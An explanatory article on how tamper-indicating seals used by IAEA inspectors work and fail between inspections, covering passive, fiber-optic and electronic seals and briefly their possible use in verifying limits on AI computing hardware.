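# How reliable are tamper-indicating seals between inspections?

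## What does an intact seal tell an inspector?

A tamper-indicating seal records unauthorized opening, so that someone who returns later can tell whether a container, door or instrument has stayed shut. The foil under the cap of a medicine bottle is a seal, and so is the numbered metal bolt through the latch of a shipping container. In arms control, inspectors put seals on things they have examined and cannot stay to watch. The best-known user is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspectors attach seals, some no larger than a coin, to casks and hatches and examine them on later visits.

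The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, on nuclear material, on critical equipment in the facilities and on its own instruments. Its *Annual Report 2024* gives about 25,800 for 2024, a total that includes other containment systems. The latest figure, from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), is more than 24,000 for 2025. These figures count checks rather than seals in place. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, an average of about eight seals per verification.

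### Seals, locks and alarms

A seal leaves a record of tampering for an inspector to find later. It doesn't have to resist entry like a lock or alert someone during an entry like an alarm, so a thin wire that any pair of cutters would go through in a second can be a good seal. People in the field confuse these functions surprisingly often. Maerli and Johnston (2002), in *Safeguarding This and Verifying That*, object to the phrase "tamper-proof seal" because a seal is meant to detect tampering, not resist it. Some seals also perform these other functions (a heavy bolt takes effort to cut, and some electronic seals can transmit a warning), but an inspector who relies on a seal is relying on the record it leaves.

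Someone defeats a seal by opening the sealed item and resealing it, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected. Cutting the seal off does not defeat it, because the inspector finds a cut wire or a bare latch and knows that somebody may have been inside. Whether a seal has held depends partly on the inspector, because even a clumsy repair is a defeat if nobody notices it.

A host (the state or operator whose facility the inspectors have sealed) can still cheat by cutting a seal's wire. It can blame a forklift, or cut the wire openly and finish long before the next visit. But it cannot then pretend that nothing happened. Under nuclear safeguards, as Maerli and Johnston explain, the agency only has to conclude that it is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion"; it does not have to prove that material went missing. A missing seal can make that conclusion more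 likely unless inspectors can measure the contents again.

### Four steps from the seal to the contents

The IAEA describes the reasoning as a single step: if a seal shows no tampering, the inspector knows that nobody has touched the material. That is too quick. The inspector is really relying on four claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true:

1. This is the seal that the inspector installed.
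2. Nobody has opened it since.
3. The container has no other way in.
4. So the contents are unchanged.

An intact seal could be a good counterfeit, which shows no signs of tampering because nobody has tampered with it. *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) distinguishes a tag, which identifies an item uniquely, from a seal, which detects access. A treaty seal must do both, so it needs a unique identifier, a feature that marks it as the one the inspector left and is ideally impossible to copy. A printed serial number is a poor identifier because anyone can print the same number.

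A genuine seal can also have been tampered with. Many treaty seals are loop seals, in which a wire or optical fiber passes through the closure and ends inside the seal body. Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn (2014) set two conditions for single-use loop seals in *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities*. Nobody can have pulled the wire out of the body without leaving a trace, and nobody can have opened the body to free or replace the wire. The prototype seal they describe has some features to establish identity and quite different ones to reveal opening, which suggests that one solution does not cover both problems.

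A seal secures only one closure, so however good it is, an intruder can go through the container's back panel without touching it. Smartt and colleagues point out that inspectors may struggle to see the back and bottom of a container, let alone confirm that the whole container is sound.

Even when the seal is genuine and unopened and the container is sound, the contents may not be what the inspector thinks. The inspector may have been wrong about them on the day of sealing, or they may have changed while the container was shut. A block of metal mostly can't change this way, but if the container holds a computer with a network cable, its operator can replace all of its software from another building.

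An example with invented numbers shows how these failures interact. Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the host has got into a container, always by way of the seal, and that an untouched seal always looks untouched. If half of all defeated seals pass inspection, finding an apparently intact seal lowers that chance to about 5%. If only one defeated seal in twenty passes, it lowers the chance to about 0.6%. Now suppose that half of the original 10% was the chance of entry through the back panel, which leaves the seal untouched. Even with the better seal, the chance then falls only to about 5.5%, slightly higher than with the poor seal on a container that can be entered only through the seal.

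The calculation also makes seals seem more reliable than they are, because it treats the decision to open a container as unrelated to the chance of doing so undetected. A sensible host would open one only after working out how to leave the seal looking intact.

### Continuity of knowledge and the use protocol

Inspectors want continuity of knowledge, which means justified confidence that an item has not changed since they last verified it. While they have it, they only need to check the seal. If they lose it, they have to open the item and measure everything again, provided the host allows it. Inspectors use seals alongside other equipment, especially cameras, of which the IAEA had 1,359 operating or ready for use at the end of 2024.

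In February 2026 the IAEA reported a "loss of continuity of knowledge" in Iran and called for action "with the utmost urgency", according to PBS. Iran had told the agency that threats and acts of aggression made normal safeguards impracticable. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Iran has not said how much of its enriched uranium survived the US and Israeli attacks, or where it is. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

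It makes sense to want both checks, because a bombed building may have openings that no seal covers, and intact seals there would not prove that nothing was removed. In late August, Iran's atomic chief, Mohammad Eslami, was still ruling out inspections of the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime conditions was approved, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV. Inspectors can learn nothing from any seals at those sites, even intact ones, until they can examine them.

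A seal's reliability depends a good deal on its use protocol, which covers all the procedures around the seal, from purchase and storage to installation, inspection, records and disposal. Blank seals missing from a storeroom or a wrong entry in a logbook can make even excellent hardware unreliable. With the IAEA's traditional metal seal, the inspector checks the wire and the enclosure on site, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to Vienna for further examination, so the protocol includes the security of that journey. For a newer seal, which the agency planned to use more widely from 2023, the inspector has a handheld reader that gives a result on the spot. The reader also logs who attached the seal, where and when, which staff used to record by hand.

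Both of these are passive seals, which need no power while they are attached. An active seal has a power supply, monitors its own loop or housing, and logs events. Roughly speaking, a passive seal can show whether somebody opened the item, and an active seal may also show when. But with an active seal, the inspector has to trust electronics that have spent months in the host's building.

### Why treaties are a hard case

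Most seals are used under easier conditions than those in treaty monitoring. A company that seals a truck is worried about a thief who has a few hours on the road, and its own or its customer's staff are waiting at the destination. Johnston and Maerli draw a similar contrast between two uses of nuclear safeguards. A state guarding its own material owns the building, and its adversary is a thief or a disloyal employee. When an international agency monitors a treaty, the adversary is the state that signed it, which owns the material, the building, the fences and even the walls that hold the inspectors' cameras. They remark that few other settings involve openly installing security equipment on an adversary's premises.

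Owning the facility gives the host several advantages if it wants to defeat a seal. Its staff can be alone with the seal for months between visits. The host can insist, for legitimate safety and counter-espionage reasons, on understanding and approving any equipment that enters the facility, so the inspectors cannot count on keeping the seal's design secret. A host that knows the design can build copies and practise on them until it has a method it is willing to risk on the real seal. Sometimes the host's own employees have to attach the seal while the inspectors watch, because the host does not want foreigners handling its containers.

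A host state can also hire experts in electronics, encryption and covert entry. Johnston and Maerli estimate that it has a million to a billion times the people and money of an individual or small group. I wouldn't rely on that range, since no state would put its whole population to work on a seal, but a well-funded team of specialists is enough of a threat. Technicians who open a seal on government orders also run little personal risk because they are acting loyally, whereas a thief in a nuclear facility may face armed guards.

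A seal that is good enough against burglars may not be good enough against a government, and equipment has not always reflected this difference. According to Johnston and Maerli, the IAEA's metal cup seal began as a device for domestic use in the United States. Staff at US national laboratories said they had modified it, along with an electronic seal of similar origin, before the IAEA adopted them. Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined the modified versions and found the changes very minor. That judgment dates from 2003, before the IAEA introduced its newer seal.

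Maerli and Johnston note that international safeguards, including treaty seals, can deter cheating without being 100% reliable, whereas a single failure in guarding one's own bomb material could be a disaster. A moderate chance of being caught by inspectors may be enough to deter a government tempted to cheat. How high the chance must be depends on what happens to states that get caught, and Maerli and Johnston are pessimistic about that, since a cheating state may be able to stall, bargain or promise to behave better.

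### What there would be to seal in a data center

Inspectors verifying an agreement that limits AI computing would deal with a different set of containers. Accelerators, of which the GPU is the most familiar kind, are the chips that do the heavy computation in training and running AI models. Several of them, commonly eight, sit in a server, a metal box that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Servers slide into racks, which are steel frames about two meters tall with power, cooling and cabling. Rows of racks fill a hall, and a large data center has several halls. An agreement might cap the number of accelerators at a site, or the number that can work together on one training run. Inspectors could count the chips and trace the cables on the day of a visit. After they left, the host could move accelerators to an undeclared site, bring in extra ones, or rewire several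 small clusters into a large one, and then put everything back before the next visit. Inspectors would want the servers, racks and halls to stay as they found them, because otherwise their count would be valid only for the day they made it.

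## How do metal cup seals and other passive seals work?

The seal that IAEA inspectors use most widely is a loop of wire with its ends shut inside two small metal cups. It is also called a metal cap seal, CAPS or E-CAP. The agency has used it since the 1960s, and in 2020 it said its staff distributed and verified more than 15,000 a year. The materials cost about a dollar, and inspectors carry the seals in their luggage.

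### To the facility and back to Vienna

Before a metal cup seal is used, staff at the agency's headquarters in Vienna mark the inside by hand, in addition to the number that every seal carries. Heidi Smartt, who develops seals at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the staff scratch the metal, add solder and take an image of the result. The scratches and solder never form quite the same pattern twice, even when the same person makes them, so the agency itself would struggle to reproduce the pattern in the image.

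At the facility, the inspector runs a wire through the closure, such as the hasp on a container's lid, and back to the seal's base. Wagman, in *Small device, big effect*, explains that a double copper cap then snaps onto the base, with the wire threaded between them. The identifying marks are on the inner surfaces of the cap and base, so the host's staff can't see them while the seal is closed.

The inspector returns months or years later, cuts off the old seal and attaches a new one. Staff in Vienna open the old seal and compare its marks with the image. A match shows that the agency issued this seal, but not that it stayed shut. To judge that, the staff look for signs of interference in the metal and the wire. Smartt called this examination "relatively subjective", since they feel the seal and study it for anything that worries them. The evidence that the seal is genuine is therefore much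 stronger than the evidence that nobody opened it.

### The cost of waiting for a result

Staff at headquarters can take the seal apart and examine it without the host watching. But by the time they reach a verdict, the inspector has left the site.

Suppose an inspector replaces a seal on March 1, and the staff in Vienna discover on April 1 that the old one was a counterfeit. The new seal protects whatever was inside the container on March 1, but nobody measured the contents that day because the old seal looked fine. The agency has to send someone back to ask to open the container, and the host has had a month to prepare an explanation or move material elsewhere. The host can also argue that the damage happened on the way to Vienna. If the inspector had found the counterfeit on site, the inspector could have asked to open the container that afternoon.

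Returning the seals for examination is also expensive. Smartt estimated that examining them takes about two of the agency's staff. If they handled 15,000 seals a year and did nothing else, they would have about 15 minutes for each seal. If each employee cost the agency $150,000 a year (an assumed figure), examination would add $20 to the cost of each one-dollar seal.

### The Field Verifiable Passive Seal

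In 2020 the IAEA asked outside inventors for ideas for a better passive loop seal and published about 40 requirements. *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, a Sandia paper by White, Parada and colleagues (2024), lists several of them. The agency wanted a seal that an inspector could check in place with as few external tools as possible, with a unique identifier and a body that would itself show tampering. The seal had to stay intact after a 1.2-meter fall and after being stepped on, and to withstand temperatures from −50 to +150 °C for up to three years. A set of slides on the same project, also titled *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023), adds that the seal must hold its wire under a constant load of up to 30 kg.

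Some of these requirements address accidents and weather more than deliberate tampering, but they also matter for detection. If a wire could slip out when somebody caught a sleeve on it, an inspector who found it loose would not know whether the host had tampered with it or it had come loose by accident.

The agency was also developing its own design. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) described the work as a balance between cost, security and usability. They expected the old seal to be hard to replace because it was so ingrained in safeguards culture. The IAEA demonstrated the resulting Field Verifiable Passive Seal in 2022. It is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, a tough plastic. An inspector can attach it without tools, and it needs no maintenance. Patterns etched into the surfaces of its components uniquely identify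 each seal, replacing the scratches and solder used in the old one.

The handheld reader for the new seal has its own software, lens and light. At installation, the inspector uses it to take three reference photographs, which go to headquarters. On a later visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the new pictures with the old ones. Nicolette Seyffert, an information security officer at the agency, which designed the seal, said that the reader makes it "immediately obvious" whether somebody has tampered with a seal, but gave no detection rate. The reader can only detect tampering that changes how the seal looks in the photographs.

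When seals are checked in the field, the inspector also has to trust the reader. The decisive comparison for a metal cup seal happens in a building that the agency controls, but for the new seal it happens inside the host's facility, so the agency has to protect the reader and its stored photographs as carefully as it used to protect returned seals.

The agency first made the new seals for pilot use and intends to retire the metal cup seal. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, describes the new seal as continuing "to gradually replace" the old one, but gives neither a count nor an end date. The total that Xinhua reported for 2025 combines all types of seal, so it doesn't show how many are new. The agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, which gives some idea of how many it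 has to replace. Inspectors in 2026 are probably still using both designs.

### Adhesive labels and optical fibers

Other passive seals use different methods to confirm a seal's identity and show whether it has been opened. Some allowed inspectors to check them on site long before the new IAEA seal did.

| Seal | What identifies it | What reveals opening | Where the check takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
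| Metal cup seal | Scratches and solder inside the cups | Damage to the wire or metal | Wire on site, seal body at headquarters |
| Field Verifiable Passive Seal | Etched surface patterns | Differences from the reference photographs | On site |
| Adhesive seal | Usually a printed number or design | A torn, stretched or lifted label | On site, usually by eye |
| Cobra seal | A random pattern of light from cut fibers | A changed pattern or a damaged body | On site, with a camera |

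An adhesive seal is a sticky label placed across a joint, with a film that tears or changes appearance when somebody peels it. It can seal a flat seam, such as the edge of a cabinet door, that has no opening for a wire. If the seal is identified only by printing, it is easier to counterfeit. Dust, damp and heat also affect how well the glue holds, so a corner may lift even if nobody has tampered with it. An adhesive seal is therefore more suitable for sealing a container overnight during an inspection than for three years.

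The Cobra seal replaces the metal wire with a bundle of thin plastic optical fibers. As the inspector closes the seal body, a blade inside cuts some of the fibers at random. Light entering one end of the bundle comes out of the other as a pattern of bright and dark dots. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares it with a new photograph at each visit. Closing the seal creates the pattern, so nobody can prepare a copy in advance. Because the light has to travel all the way around the loop, the photograph is also evidence of whether the loop is intact. To protect the seal body, one version has particles of hematite, an iron mineral, embedded in it, and penetrating the material irreversibly disturbs their arrangement.

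*Cobra Sealing System* (Vodrazka and Cermak, 1991) reported that the IAEA installed almost sixty Cobra seals at two Canadian facilities after field trials. Inspectors could check the seals in extreme weather without replacing them, which saved a lot of time and made visits less intrusive. The installers had to choose conduits and housings to protect the seals from the environment. At about $100 each, Cobra seals cost far more to buy than metal cup seals. Under the staff costs assumed above, a Cobra would have to stay in place for about five checks to become cheaper, excluding the cost of the reader and the inspectors' time.

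Savannah River National Laboratory's *Hydra Tamper Indicating Seal* describes a newer design that also gets its identity when it is closed. The inspector puts the ends of the wire into a clear acrylic cube and pushes in a plunger filled with glue and reflective particles. The glue spreads through the gap around the plunger, and a reader hardens it with ultraviolet light. The reader then takes eight photographs, two of each face under different lighting, which the inspector can repeat later without removing the seal. The laboratory placed Hydra seals in a nuclear storage facility for a 12-month test, but its own staff have assembled every seal so far, and it expects to need design changes to make manufacturing easier and cheaper.

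A seal also has to suit the conditions where it will be used. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States ran environmental tests on four seals for a storage facility at Mayak in Russia: the Cobra seal, the metal cup seal with the IAEA's scratched marks, another mechanical seal, and a brand of tamper tape. Los Alamos carried out a separate vulnerability assessment, since a seal that withstands the climate may still be easy to defeat. Russian organizations would have had to accept the environmental results before anyone used the seals at Mayak.

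### A seal that turns black by itself

Sandia's engineers wanted to make tampering so obvious that inspectors would not have to feel a piece of metal to judge whether it had occurred. Their prototype, the Puck, is a clear plastic disc about 30 mm across and 15 mm high. It contains chopped-up water beads in several colors, made of the absorbent material used in diapers. The beads hold L-DOPA, a chemical that forms a dark pigment when it meets oxygen. While the shell is intact, the inspector sees colored fragments whose random arrangement uniquely identifies the seal. If somebody breaks the shell, air gets in and the contents turn black. The reaction is irreversible, so an intruder cannot restore the colors by resealing the shell.

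The wire is the hardest part to seal because it has to pass through the shell without letting air in. It enters and leaves through soft, rubbery plugs that close around it. Small teeth grip it like those in a cable tie, so it slides in only one direction, and a hard enough pull collapses a plastic cone and lets air in. Smartt and colleagues first hoped that glue inside the plugs would hold the wire, but they decided that it could not meet the IAEA's 30 kg requirement and switched to a mechanical grip.

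White and colleagues assembled 83 Pucks in an airtight glovebox for further testing. One gave a false alarm after they took it out of the glovebox, and four more changed color after they inserted the wire. Removing the wire from working seals turned them black, as it should. Five failures in 83 would be tolerable if they always happened this early, since an inspector who saw a seal turn black during installation could replace it.

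The remaining Pucks showed no damage after falls of 1, 2 and 3 meters, and they withstood crushing forces of up to 350 pounds (about 160 kg) from two directions. The team also kept Pucks at temperatures between −30 and 70 °C for up to four days. Those at 40 °C or below looked unchanged, while those at 55 and 70 °C darkened noticeably, though less than in a full false alarm. Up to 500 hours of ultraviolet light had a similar effect. The heated seals still turned fully black within an hour or two when the team drilled into them. But the heat test, at most four days at 70 °C, was much less demanding than the IAEA's requirement of three years at up to 150 °C.

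In the radiation test, the team left eight Pucks without wires near a plutonium-beryllium neutron source for 12 days. The ones touching the source went almost completely black, and drilling into them afterwards made no visible difference. Others sat 15 to 20 cm away and received about 100 millirem an hour, enough for a US radiation worker to reach the annual limit in 50 hours. These looked like an unirradiated Puck, and the ones the team drilled turned completely black within 30 minutes. So the seal might work in many storage rooms, though not in direct contact with a strong source.

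The worst problem was that Pucks with plugs darkened at room temperature even when nobody touched them. After three or four months, they could be dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for tampered ones. To find the cause, the team built 85 more, five each of 17 variations. They changed the number of plugs and the filler around the beads, separated the beads from the plugs, and painted some plugs with clear nail polish. None of the variations with plugs was much better than the original. Only the Pucks with solid lids and no plugs stayed fresh for more than four months, but they are useless as loop seals because a wire can't go through them. White and colleagues suspect that the plug material dries out, becomes porous and lets in tiny amounts of air, and they were looking for a substitute.

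A better rubber may fix this leak, but the trade-off between detecting small breaches and avoiding false alarms is harder to remove. To reveal a small breach, the beads must change permanently when exposed to a little oxygen, and a slow leak supplies the same amount over a longer time. Less sensitive beads would give fewer false alarms from leaks but might also let a quick, careful intrusion go undetected.

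False alarms quickly weaken the evidence a seal provides. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the host has opened a container, and that opening it always turns the seal black. If only one untouched seal in a hundred also goes black, finding a black seal raises the chance to about 92%. If half of all untouched seals have gone black by the time of the visit, it raises the chance to only about 18%. The host could also wait until a seal had darkened by itself, then open the container without changing the seal's color. The Puck could still be useful if inspectors came every month or two, but IAEA visits can be as much as a few years apart.

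The copper and brass in a metal cup seal do not turn black after four months on a shelf, but the signs of an intrusion may be so faint that a trained examiner has to search for them.

### Why old seals and old designs help an attacker

A seal becomes less trustworthy the longer it stays in place, even if it ages well. White and colleagues describe periodic replacement as a best practice because time gives an adversary more opportunity to plan an attack and, if it succeeds, to exploit the container. The host's staff can study how the seal sits on its wire and wait for a quiet time to tamper with it. Ordinary wear may also help them, since a fresh scratch attracts less attention on a seal that is already scratched.

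Inspectors replace a metal cup seal at every check because checking it destroys the loop. They can check a Cobra seal or the IAEA's new seal in the field and leave it in place, which accounts for much of the saving. An agency that moves to field checks therefore needs a replacement schedule, or it may leave the same seal on a cask for a decade because it keeps passing inspection.

Replacing a seal helps only against later tampering. If the host has already defeated the old seal and the inspector misses it, the new seal will secure a container whose contents have changed. The inspector needs to examine the old seal properly before relying on the new one, and may sometimes need to measure the contents as well.

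Replacing one metal cup seal with another also doesn't fix weaknesses in the design. A method of defeating one seal may work on thousands of others, and it stays useful for as long as the agency keeps buying the same design. A host that found such a method in 1990 could still have been using it in 2020. White and colleagues argue for retiring designs as well as individual seals for this reason. When they wrote, the metal cup seal had been in service for more than 45 years.

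A gradual changeover has advantages, though, because inspectors know how an old design wears and what an innocent dent in it looks like, while a new one may have faults that take months to appear, as the Puck did. But it also lets a host with both designs in its building choose to attack a container that still has the old one. The agency can limit that choice by putting the new seals on its most sensitive material first.

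## What do electronic and fiber-optic seals add?

An active seal's dated log is especially useful on anything that staff have to open regularly. If a hatch over a fuel pond opens twice a month, somebody has to cut and replace a metal cup seal each time, whereas an active seal can stay in use and record each opening. Active seals are a small minority, though. Around 2006 the IAEA used about 2,000 of them a year and some 30,000 passive ones, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013).

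### How a fiber loop produces a log

Most active seals in safeguards have a loop of optical fiber instead of wire. An inspector threads the fiber through the closure and plugs both ends into a small box, which contains a light source, a detector, a clock, a processor, memory and a battery. From then on the seal works like this:

1. The light source sends a short pulse into one end of the fiber.
2. The detector checks that the pulse comes out of the other end.
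3. If no pulse arrives, the processor logs an opening with the date and time. It logs a closing when the light comes back.
4. The processor combines each log entry with a secret key to compute a short code, and stores the code with the entry.
5. The inspector downloads the log with a reader on site, or the seal sends it over a network. The inspector's software then checks every code.

Cryptographers call the short code a message authentication code. Nobody without the key can compute the right code for an altered entry, so if the host changes an opening time from 02:15 to 14:15, the check fails. A host might instead delete an incriminating message or resend an old "loop closed" message. The Ceramic Seal, a prototype that Smartt and colleagues described in 2014, guards against both by computing the code from the key, the seal's identity number, the time and a message count that never repeats.

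Encryption, which hides the contents of a message, is a separate step from authentication. Inspectors mainly need authentication, because they have to know that a log is genuine. The host may care more about encryption, since a record of when doors open could reveal how a plant runs.

Sending pulses instead of steady light saves power but leaves short gaps, about an eighth of a second in the IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS). The light travels through a fiber core 9 micrometers across, much thinner than a hair, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) states that there is no known way to splice such a fiber between pulses.

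An intruder might also try to supply the detector with light that has not traveled through the loop. *The Development and Application of the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array* (2010) describes a Sandia seal that sends a coded signal through the fiber, so light from an ordinary lamp should not work as a substitute. The IAEA was still looking for better protection a decade later, and its *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* includes plans to test an inexpensive Los Alamos technique for detecting tampering with this type of fiber.

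Two US laboratories have worked on quantum seals, which rely on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state of light exactly, so an intruder who intercepts the light and sends on a substitute disturbs that state. *Fiber-Optic Quantum Seal* (Urayama, Brif and colleagues, 2021) describes Sandia's version, which is for large storage sites. Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* describes Oak Ridge National Laboratory's version as a response to a "known tampering vulnerability" in certain optical seals, without naming the seals. Judging by this work, experts on fiber loops don't consider the problem solved.

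### VACOSS, EOSS and the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array

The IAEA's first electronic seal, the Variable Coding Seal System (VACOSS), dates from the late 1970s. Germany's support program for the agency developed the production model. *The Design and Quality Assurance of the VACOSS Series Production Model* (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1988) describes a microprocessor that monitors the fiber and a lithium battery that lasts more than a year. The seal could store only ten fiber events. If a door opened twice a week and each opening and closing counted as an event, the memory would fill in less than three weeks. By 1998 the IAEA was asking for seals with room for 1,000 events.

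EOSS, the successor, has a much better protected housing. The sensitive electronics sit in an inner compartment and the batteries and connectors in an outer one, so agency staff can change a battery without disturbing the electronics. Microswitches detect any opening of the inner housing, and a foil of very fine wires covers its inside to detect drilling. When the seal detects an intrusion, it erases its keys and can no longer produce valid codes, even if the intruder closes the housing neatly. (Anti-evidence seals, described in the next section, also work by erasing a secret.) An emergency battery that lasts about ten years powers the erasure, so removing the main batteries doesn't prevent it.

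The Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA) is a set of wireless seals that report to a shared collection unit, which Sandia calls a translator. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) describes a battery-powered seal with up to 50 meters of fiber, a clock, a temperature sensor and memory. The translator passes the seals' messages to inspectors, on site or abroad. One translator can serve a storeroom full of containers without a data cable to each one.

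| | VACOSS | EOSS | RMSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Optical fiber with light pulses | More than 1,000 m of fiber, with about eight pulses a second | Up to 50 m of plastic fiber, with coded pulses |
| Battery life | About 18 months | Two to three years, with external power as an option | Four to five years or more |
| Housing | Monitors its case and battery | Microswitches, wire foil and key erasure | Tamper sensors, key erasure and a swirl-patterned case |
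| Status | Without manufacturer support by 2011 | In use, but the IAEA has begun to replace it | Approved by the IAEA for routine use by 2016 |

In August 2025 the IAEA reported that a newer design, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had started to replace EOSS and was in use at eight facilities in four states. The agency had also finalized the design of a wireless version. The RMSA's present role is less clear. *Safeguards at Sandia National Laboratories* (Haddal, May 2016) reported that the IAEA was starting to buy and deploy it, but there doesn't seem to be a published count of how many were installed.

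Active seals usually cost more than passive ones, but a higher price is a poor guide to how well a seal resists attack, as the next section shows. The log an active seal keeps is a better reason to buy one.

### Uses for a dated log

An active seal logs each opening, so staff can open a door when they need to and the inspector can check the openings afterwards. Suppose an operator declares one opening for maintenance, on March 3 from 09:10 to 09:40. The log shows that opening and a six-minute one at 02:15 on March 9, which the inspector can then ask about. A metal cup seal would not have revealed the second opening, because the maintenance crew would already have cut the seal on March 3.

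The IAEA lets the host's staff attach an EOSS, provided that an inspector verifies it before anyone detaches it. This could save inspectors many trips to Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) predicts that staff there will seal and unseal transport casks about once a day for several decades, too often for inspectors to handle every seal. When the host attaches a seal, the inspector has to check that the fiber passes through the closure, because light would also travel through a fiber looped around a nearby pipe.

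The log can't show what people did while the door was open, so inspectors match its entries to camera images. The IAEA sets its cameras to take pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. If a camera takes a picture every ten minutes, a six-minute opening at a random time has a 40% chance of falling between two pictures, and a host who knew the schedule could raise that chance by timing the opening.

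An electronic seal can close this gap by triggering the camera whenever the loop opens. Schoeneman, in *Applications of Next Generation Remote Monitoring System Technologies (NGRMS)*, warns that an ordinary trigger signal is easy to counterfeit. In the Sandia system Schoeneman describes, a door switch therefore sends an authenticated message, and equipment at the camera verifies it before the camera takes a picture. The seal's clock also has to agree with the camera's. If the seal's clock is five minutes slow, an inspector may match the opening to a picture of an empty corridor.

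A date also limits how much an inspector has to reconstruct after a breach. If the log shows that a loop first opened on June 4, the inspector can concentrate on images and shipping records from that day on. With a passive seal last checked in January, the opening could have happened at any time in the five months since that check.

In a large storage facility, inspectors also need to know which container somebody opened. *ReflectoActive Seals for Materials Control and Accountability* describes a system that continuously monitors fiber loops attached to large arrays of containers. When a loop breaks, a computer locates the break using an optical time-domain reflectometer, which sends light down the fiber and times the reflection. Inspectors can then open one container instead of remeasuring hundreds.

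### A key made from manufacturing flaws

All these seals store a secret key, which an intruder could try to extract. Sandia's SecuritySeal avoids this by deriving its key from a physical unclonable function, which uses random manufacturing variation as a fingerprint. Even circuits made to the same design never have exactly the same electrical resistances, and these differences are impractical to reproduce.

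Nextgov's *Physical security tech goes nuclear* describes a prototype seal, slightly larger than a credit card, with a film that sticks to a container. A circuit in the film has small random variations in resistance, from which the seal derives a private key. To check the seal, a reader sends it a query, and the seal needs the key to produce the right response. Lifting or sliding the film changes the resistances and therefore the key, so the seal produces the wrong response.

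The same physical feature of the SecuritySeal identifies the seal and reveals tampering, unlike the scratches in a metal cup seal, which only identify it. The SecuritySeal shows when the tampering happened only if a reader queries it regularly.

Machine Design's *High-Tech Seal Provides Another Level of Security* (2015) states that nobody can counterfeit the seal because each one has a unique response. Uniqueness alone doesn't prevent counterfeiting, since signatures are also unique and people forge them. The claim depends on whether a well-equipped host could measure the circuit and imitate its responses, and neither article reports a test of this. The designers also have to allow for resistance changing with temperature and age, so they face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed intrusions as the Puck's designers. In August 2015, Sandia was looking for a company to license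 the technology.

### Why a genuine message can be false

A valid authentication code is strong evidence that a message came from a device with the right key and that nobody has altered it since, but it isn't evidence that the message is true. If an intruder has tricked the detector into registering an intact loop, the seal will send an authenticated report that the loop is closed, whether or not the report is encrypted. If the intruder went in through the back of the container instead, the report will be accurate but won't reveal the entry.

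The Ceramic Seal's electronics can detect damage inside the seal body or separation of the cap from the base. But in the version that Smartt and colleagues described, the electronics could not monitor the seal's wire. An authenticated report that showed no problems therefore covered only the body, and the inspector needed another instrument to check the wire.

Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, conclude that seals and standard encryption techniques do not sufficiently protect monitoring data in international safeguards, especially against electronic and physical attacks. They propose a cipher that combines a one-time pad, which is a random key used only once, with simple substitution of digits. Data recorded before an intruder breaks into the equipment stay secure even if nobody notices the intrusion. They promise only "good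 security" for data recorded afterwards, and no cipher can ensure that a detector gives true readings once an intruder controls it.

Sandia National Laboratories recommends authenticating the signal at the sensor, because the host could otherwise alter it on its way to the device that adds the authentication code. Some older equipment can't do this, so the IAEA runs its cable through metal conduit, which inspectors examine by eye. Sandia calls for a better method in its slides.

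Schoeneman explains that engineers have to choose carefully which events will make a seal destroy its keys, because with a bad choice, a harmless event may disable the seal or a real intrusion may leave the keys in place. Part of the housing's protection also comes from surface features that show damage. Somebody has to document these features before installation and inspect them later, so even a seal that inspectors can read from Vienna needs an occasional visit.

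### Dead batteries, shared keys and obsolete readers

If an active seal's main battery runs out, the seal stops checking the loop, and the inspector has no evidence about the period after the log ends. A metal cup seal avoids this problem because it needs no power. An active seal can run on external power, but the host normally supplies the electricity, so the seal still needs batteries to cover power cuts.

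In many seals, the device that checks a message holds the same secret key as the seal that produced it, so somebody who extracted the key from that device could forge the seal's messages. The Ceramic Seal accepts its keys only once, which prevents anyone from loading new ones later, but its reader also contains a copy.

Shared keys also make it hard for two organizations to use one seal. Euratom, which inspects nuclear material in the European Union, could not independently authenticate EOSS data because the IAEA kept the key at its headquarters. Haddal reports that a US-German review found this problem, among others. The review recommended pairs of keys, in which the seal signs messages with a private key and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Someone who stole a reader would get only the public key, which can't be used to forge messages. The word "asymmetric" in the name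 of the IAEA's newest active seal suggests that it uses this method.

The same review found that EOSS relied partly on an aging encryption method, Triple DES, and that parts and software might become obsolete. It projected that the seal would remain in use for at least another ten years. *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, by Smartt, Brotz and colleagues, examined the seal's use in Germany through reactor operation, spent fuel removal and decommissioning, which can take much longer than the useful life of computer equipment.

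PNNL considered an even longer period for the store at Mayak in Russia, which had a planned life of 50 years. It recommended the metal cup seal over an electronic tag, partly because the tag's reader and software might well become obsolete in that time. The tags also failed easily when exposed to static discharges, though PNNL was unsure whether this would matter at the site.

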